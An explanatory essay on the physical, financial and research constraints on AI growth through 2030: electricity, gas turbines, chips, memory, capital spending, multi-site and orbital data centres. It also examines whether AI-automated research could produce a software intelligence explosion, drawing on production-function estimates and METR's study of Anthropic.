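A company can avoid some of the wait by making its own electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid was too small. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

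Buyers also have to wait for gas turbines. Kaufman (2025) wrote in February 2025 that GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer, had a backlog of roughly a decade. Companies can still rent mobile units, buy smaller engines or pay another buyer for an earlier place in the queue, but these options are limited and usually more expensive. But the United States has expanded gas power quickly before, adding a net 250 gigawatts between 2000 and 2010, or 25 gigawatts a year.

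AI companies can afford to pay a lot for electricity because chips cost so much more. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast works this out for an H100:

1. The chip costs about $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts in total.
2. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions. That comes to between $1,500 and $4,000 for each chip.
3. Running the plant adds about $2,000 over the chip's life.

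Even the more expensive plant would therefore add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computation is falling faster than the energy it uses. A company willing to spend $100 billion on chips would probably spend another $40 billion on power rather than leave the chips unused.

Money can't shorten every delay, but total construction times have remained fairly short. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, including cooling. In late 2025 it expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach a gigawatt in July 2026. Abilene had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April, but by November it had about 824 megawatts of computing hardware, or roughly a gigawatt with cooling, so the delay was probably no more than four months.

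### Chips and memory

In a step called advanced packaging, manufacturers mount an AI chip's processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can deliver data much faster than ordinary memory, and connect them. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the main obstacles to making more AI chips. Processor production was less of a problem, because the H100 chips planned for 2024 needed only about 5% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's production capacity for chips of that generation.

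TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024 and then increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Epoch AI expected the number of processors for AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Each chip's performance in 16-bit arithmetic has improved about 1.38-fold a year over the long run, so the computing power added each year would be 1.8 to 2.8 times that added the year before. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, near the top of that range, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

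Other suppliers are growing as well. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 800,000. The total computing power shipped rose even more, by 100%, because the newer chips are faster.

Memory production is harder to expand. In 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they could make until 2026. One analyst firm expected production to grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, while the leading manufacturer, SK Hynix, expected demand to grow by 60%. Much of the early increase came from factories that had been making ordinary memory. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and memory only 1.45-fold, the memory available per unit of computing power falls by about 40% a year. The shortage of memory chips that the IEA reported in 2026 fits this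 pattern. AI companies can outbid phone makers for a while, but further growth then requires more factories.

Users already want more AI output than existing chips can provide. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better use of hardware fills some of the gap. Epoch AI found in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it had grown 2.6-fold.

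### Money

Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of American GDP, and that worldwide spending on data centres will reach almost $1 trillion. If the American total grew 1.9-fold a year, like the cost of the leading supercomputers, it would be $4.6 trillion in 2029, about 14% of today's GDP. No peacetime investment boom has come close to that, so spending growth has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy much larger.

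Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are already near the limit of what they can pay from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would force them to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. In August, an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

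Lenders and shareholders will keep funding data centres only if they expect people to use them. The energy analyst Amory Lovins warns that speculation could lead to at least $100 billion of unnecessary construction. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry said information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. That forecast was far too high because the demand did not appear, and an AI forecast could fail the same way even if every turbine and transformer arrived on time.

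### Which shortage comes first

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Anthropic has complained of years-long delays to data centres, power stations and transmission lines. Fortune (2025) contrasts the United States with China, where an analyst who toured its AI centres found that people considered energy a solved problem.

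Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that almost everyone overstates the American power problem. According to Ostrovsky, the main reasons are that electricity is cheap compared with chips, gas turbines can start quickly, and flexible data centres could use spare grid capacity. He also notes that American generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, so its past growth doesn't show how fast it could grow. He concludes that supply will probably keep up.

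The comparison with China supports Epoch AI's side. China has plenty of power, so it should be ahead if electricity were the main constraint. But Pilz and colleagues found that it had about 15% of the computing power in their data, while the United States had about 75%. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, running on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so it is short of good chips rather than power. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when a country has the chips but too little power.

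For the United States, a better test is whether companies are waiting for power or for chips. Chip sales and the record for power at a single site were both still growing quickly in 2026, which suggests that most chips are getting electricity somewhere. The delays in Ohio and Texas seem to affect where companies build and how many months late they are more than how much they build in total.

Chips and memory may well be the tighter limit on AI growth in 2026, but electricity would probably become the tighter limit before 2030 unless chip production slows first. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and its energy efficiency 1.4-fold, the power it needs will grow 1.8-fold a year, from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 170 at the end of 2028. All the world's data centres together have 120 gigawatts of capacity today.

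### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. It made a separate estimate of the largest run each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030, in FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
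| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between sequential steps | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, limited first by power and then by chips. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1's but only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because of more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training. Under these assumptions, it would consume about 29,000 gigawatt-hours. Pilz and colleagues reached a similar scale by extending their trends to 2030, when the leading machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Running at 40% of its full rate, that machine would take about 290 days to perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

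Two years later, the forecast seems to have underestimated the growth of data centres. It projected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the first of them were running in 2026. It also allowed for about 30 gigawatts of power for AI in the United States in 2030. AI worldwide reached that level by the end of 2025, and even if only half of it was in the United States, the country was halfway to the 2030 figure after two years.

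The supply of chips is also ahead of what the forecast required. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach 100 million for the company to have enough. The world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s at the start of 2026, and at 2.5-fold growth a year the total would pass 100 million in early 2028.

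A 6-gigawatt site would take longer. If the power capacity of the largest site doubles every ten months, one will exist at the end of 2028. If it grows only as fast as the sites now under construction imply, one will exist in early 2030. This supports Epoch AI's view that power will limit the largest single training run before chips do, although Epoch AI did not foresee that electrical transformers would take four or five years to be delivered instead of two.

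The evidence on training runs is less clear. The forecast had them growing 4-fold a year from Llama 3.1's 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to 1.6 × 10^26 in mid-2025. Grok 4 was three times larger than that. The trend reaches 10^27 by late 2026, twice the size of any known run, but many companies don't publish the size of theirs. Even if Grok 4 were still the largest run in late 2026, growth of about 4.5-fold a year from then on would reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. That is slightly slower than the roughly 5-fold annual growth since 2020.

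Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again concludes that growth can probably continue to the end of the decade. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a change in the trend.

### Training across several sites

Developers can split a training run across several sites, so no single site has to supply all the power. Chips already divide the work by each processing part of a batch of text, then combining their results to update the model's parameters. This method also works when the chips are in different cities, and Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model in more than one data centre.

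Distance adds a delay to every update. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast considers a loop of optical fibre 11,000 kilometres long that connects data centres across the United States:

1. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds.
2. A 300-day run therefore has time for at most 240 million updates.
3. If each update uses 60 million tokens, the model can learn from about 10^16 tokens in total.
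4. A model of the right size for that much text would take about 6 × 10^31 FLOP to train, 300 times the run forecast for 2030.

The amount of data to send is a tighter limit. Combining the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about five seconds through a single modern network switch, which would limit training to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies can raise this limit by installing more switches and fibre, at a cost Epoch AI considers modest for a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expected companies to build sites of several gigawatts first, since one large site is simpler to run.

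Serving users is even easier to spread out, because each request can go to whichever data centre has spare capacity. Epoch AI estimated that serving users takes about a third of AI's power, with the rest divided between training and experiments. Using several sites avoids the limits of a single local grid, but it doesn't reduce the total number of chips or amount of power needed.

### Data centres in orbit

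Some companies propose to put data centres on satellites, which can get sunlight almost all the time and don't need a grid connection. The physical requirements are large but not impossible. Generating one gigawatt takes about 3 square kilometres of solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate its heat into space. Radiating one gigawatt at 27°C takes at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiators that emit from both sides.

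Launch prices largely determine whether putting chips in orbit makes sense. If the satellites weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, including chips and radiators, and a launch costs $1,500 per kilogram, launching one gigawatt would cost $30 billion, nearly as much as the whole New Carlisle site. That weight is ambitious, and the price is about the lowest list price for a large rocket. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt gas plant without carbon capture costs $900 million to build and about $2 billion to run for five years.

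At $200 per kilogram, the launch would cost $4 billion, still more than the gas plant. Satellites also need solar panels and radiators, and technicians can't easily replace a broken chip in orbit. Unless launches become far cheaper, orbital data centres would make financial sense only for a company that couldn't get power on the ground even at several times the normal price.

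## Whether limited computing power slows AI research

If nobody could build another chip or power station, AI models could still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. AI systems now do part of this research. Some people expect a runaway process on fixed hardware, in which better AI finds better methods for producing still better AI. Others reply that researchers also need chips to test new methods.

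### Getting more from the same chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, so a method that halves the computation doubles the efficiency. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training a model to predict text equally well took 700 times less computation in 2026, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

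Many estimates of the yearly gain are close to that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, ranging from 2.8-fold to a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The paper usually cited, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, estimates a 3-fold gain for models from 2012 to 2023. But some estimates differ greatly from these, for three reasons.

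One reason the estimates differ is that they count different improvements. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds an improvement of only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same, which leaves out gains from better data. The 3-fold figure covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process, including the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

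Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer who is behind knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on a stronger model's answers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that efficiency rose 16- to 60-fold a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less computation than any earlier model. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so the trend depends on a few uncertain figures.

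A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years if the required computation fell 3-fold a year, and about 5 × 10^20 if it fell 60-fold a year. At Grok 4's assumed efficiency, 5 × 10^20 FLOP would use about as much electricity as an American household uses in 11 days. The 60-fold rate is therefore a poor guide to anything beyond a short period of catching up.

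Scale is the third reason, and it matters most for the question of fixed hardware. The paper by Anson Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing important innovations from small models and measuring the effect. These innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another 10-fold. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the resulting rates of gain as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for the largest models.

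Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model, in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computation. With 100 units of computation, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further has no effect without more chips. They also point out that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because companies kept buying more chips. If companies stopped, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

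### More researchers on the same chips

A "software-only intelligence explosion" would start when AI can do everything a human AI researcher does. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of this AI. If they double algorithmic efficiency, the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which may take less time to double it again.

These researchers would still need to run experiments, such as training a model with and without a proposed change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need for computation one of the strongest objections to the idea.

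Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs can produce. The usual one here is:

research output = (½ × computation^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computation. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, output soon stops rising unless both inputs grow. The two inputs have equal weight.

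Suppose computation and labour both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while computation stays the same:

- At σ = 0.5, r is −1. Output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.
- At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of computation times labour. Output is √1,000, or about 32.
- At σ = 2, r is 0.5. Output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
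| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 |

This dispute is hard to settle from experience because even for a tenfold increase in labour, which would be enormous by any historical standard, the results in the first column differ by little more than a factor of two.

The weights also matter. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour can multiply output by at most 1 divided by the weight of computation. If a company spends its money efficiently, this weight is about the share of its research budget that goes on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computation had a weight of two-thirds, the maximum would be 1.5-fold, compared with tenfold if the weight were 10%.

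Research can still progress at a low elasticity if companies keep buying chips. With σ = 0.5 and almost unlimited labour, doubling the computation doubles the output. The pace of research would then depend on the supply of chips, however skilled the researchers were.

### Whether good judgement can replace experiments

People who think σ is high argue that better researchers need less computation for each discovery. They can reject bad ideas before testing them, design tests that answer several questions at once, and try most ideas on small models. If results from models a thousandth of the full size also hold for the largest ones, researchers can run a thousand small experiments with the computation that one full-sized experiment would use.

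The reply is that someone eventually has to test an idea at full size. Gundlach and colleagues' findings support this, because a method that helps only at large scale looks useless in a small test. But researchers can test a method at several small sizes and look for a trend, so they may not need a full-sized run for every idea.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers how much computing power experiments need and concludes that workarounds could still allow such an explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on a model.

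Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from AI companies' spending. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of computation, and companies respond by using 26% more computation per employee, σ is about 2.6.

They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They then made two estimates, which lead to opposite conclusions:

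| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated σ | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace it |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10 | Labour cannot replace it at all |

The estimates differ because the largest models have grown so quickly. The price of a FLOP has fallen, while the price of an experiment the size of a leading model has risen faster than wages. Companies have spent a growing share of their money on computation. That looks like a switch to a cheaper input if computation is measured in FLOP, but like paying more for something indispensable if it is measured in full-sized experiments.

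Neither estimate is reliable. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, although −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. That conflicts with the later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computation for experiments as for final runs. The wrong ratio could distort both results, but only if the true ratio changed over the years.

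The assumption especially weakens the estimate based on full-sized experiments. It implies that every company could run the same number of these experiments every year, so the number whose effect Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure never varies in the data. The formula fits 98% of the variation, but a close fit is unsurprising because the training figures appear on both sides of the equation.

The other estimate has a problem too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one does not show that labour can easily replace chips. A better test would randomly give some research teams more staff and others more chips, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, but note that it would be expensive. It would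 be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

A high elasticity would not be enough for an explosion, because discoveries usually become harder to make. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, progress accelerates only if the extra research effort more than makes up for this growing difficulty. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if each discovery makes the next ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would make faster and faster progress by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this second condition fairly implausible.

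Cunningham and colleagues turned this into a calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The feedback loop has three parts:

1. An AI that gains one point makes research more productive by some percentage.
2. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%. They infer this from the past, when both roughly tripled each year.
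3. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model.

If a one-point gain makes research 15% more productive, efficiency rises 15%. At 0.065 points for each 1% rise in efficiency, the next model gains about one point (15 × 0.065). Each gain then leads to another of the same size, and progress can accelerate without more chips or people.

To estimate the actual percentage, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had not clearly made engineers faster. The newer model scores 16 points higher. In a survey about a similar model, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. At that rate, one point leads to about 0.6 more, then 0.3, and the effect dies away. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough"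 to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead rises 10-fold a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If it rises only 1.6-fold, the threshold is 36%. The disagreement about how fast efficiency rises is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

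The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 9% and 15% differ by less than a factor of two. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument that AI still automates only short pieces of research, returns diminish, and further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computation. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmark-based forecasts suggest.

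Noahpinion contrasts this with the view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from adding numbers incorrectly to solving famous problems within a few years. Persistence helps in both fields, and an AI can check its answers. Patel expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. But a computer can often check a proof with little computation, while checking a new training method requires training a model. The comparison is most convincing for improvements that an AI can test quickly, such as making a program run faster on a chip.

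Such improvements can run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress can also stall if AI improves only one part of the work. If training has two stages that each take 50 units of computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Training becomes nearly twice as efficient, but further gains are tiny until someone improves the other stage. AI research could therefore grow rapidly for a while without a lasting explosion.

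### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this.

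METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major shortage of computation, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

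This is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

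The speed-up is also recent, and one year of faster progress doesn't show that the pace will last. In May, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own reports had put the speed-up at at least 1.5 and then at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

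A new kind of model can also speed up AI progress, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic's other figures are self-reported and harder to interpret. In informal polls, staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, up from 6 times a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If productivity had really doubled, and the newer model had gained fewer than five points on the ECI, the increase would exceed the 15% threshold of Cunningham and colleagues.

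Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

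METR's estimate can be roughly compared with the production function. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, their product grows 13.5-fold a year. The ECI rises by about the same amount each time this product doubles, so for the ECI to rise 1.9 times as fast, the product must grow about 140-fold a year. If computation still grows 4.5-fold, efficiency must grow about 31-fold a year, which would have taken more than three years at its earlier rate.

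If AI caused this by tripling research output on a fixed number of chips, then with equal weights it would have taken 6 times the labour at σ = 2, 9 times at σ = 1 and 14 times at σ = 0.8. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. A 12-fold gain in productivity would fit this range, but nobody has measured the real gain well enough to choose between the values of σ. Anthropic was also adding chips, so even σ = 0.5 remains possible.

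### Waiting for results

Even with enough chips for every experiment, researchers have to wait for some experiments to finish. Eth and Davidson list the months it takes to train a model from scratch as a separate obstacle to rapid progress. If every generation of AI has to finish training before it can help design the next, and each run takes four months, a company can complete only three generations a year, however many researchers it has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the feedback loop. If each one-point gain leads to another, the loop adds three points a year with a four-month delay and 52 with a one-week delay.

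The four-month delay could shrink. If efficiency triples, the same chips can train an equally capable model in a third of the time, although companies have usually preferred to train a better one. Companies can also improve an existing model instead of starting again, or begin one training run before another ends. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. But when researchers start a run before an earlier one finishes, they cannot apply everything they will learn from the earlier run.

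People can cause delays too. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AI reviewers could remove this delay if the company trusted them.

Adding researchers can also lead to duplicated work. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, then 1,000 times as many researchers (about ten doublings) would make it about 58 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes work by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that models of an intelligence explosion should include the technology for dividing work among many researchers. AI systems might coordinate better than people, since copies of one model can share their notes almost instantly.

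Small experiments would save more time than any of this. An experiment that uses a thousandth of the computation of a 100-day training run takes 2.4 hours on the same chips. A researcher who can rely on such experiments gets ten results a day, compared with three a year from full runs.
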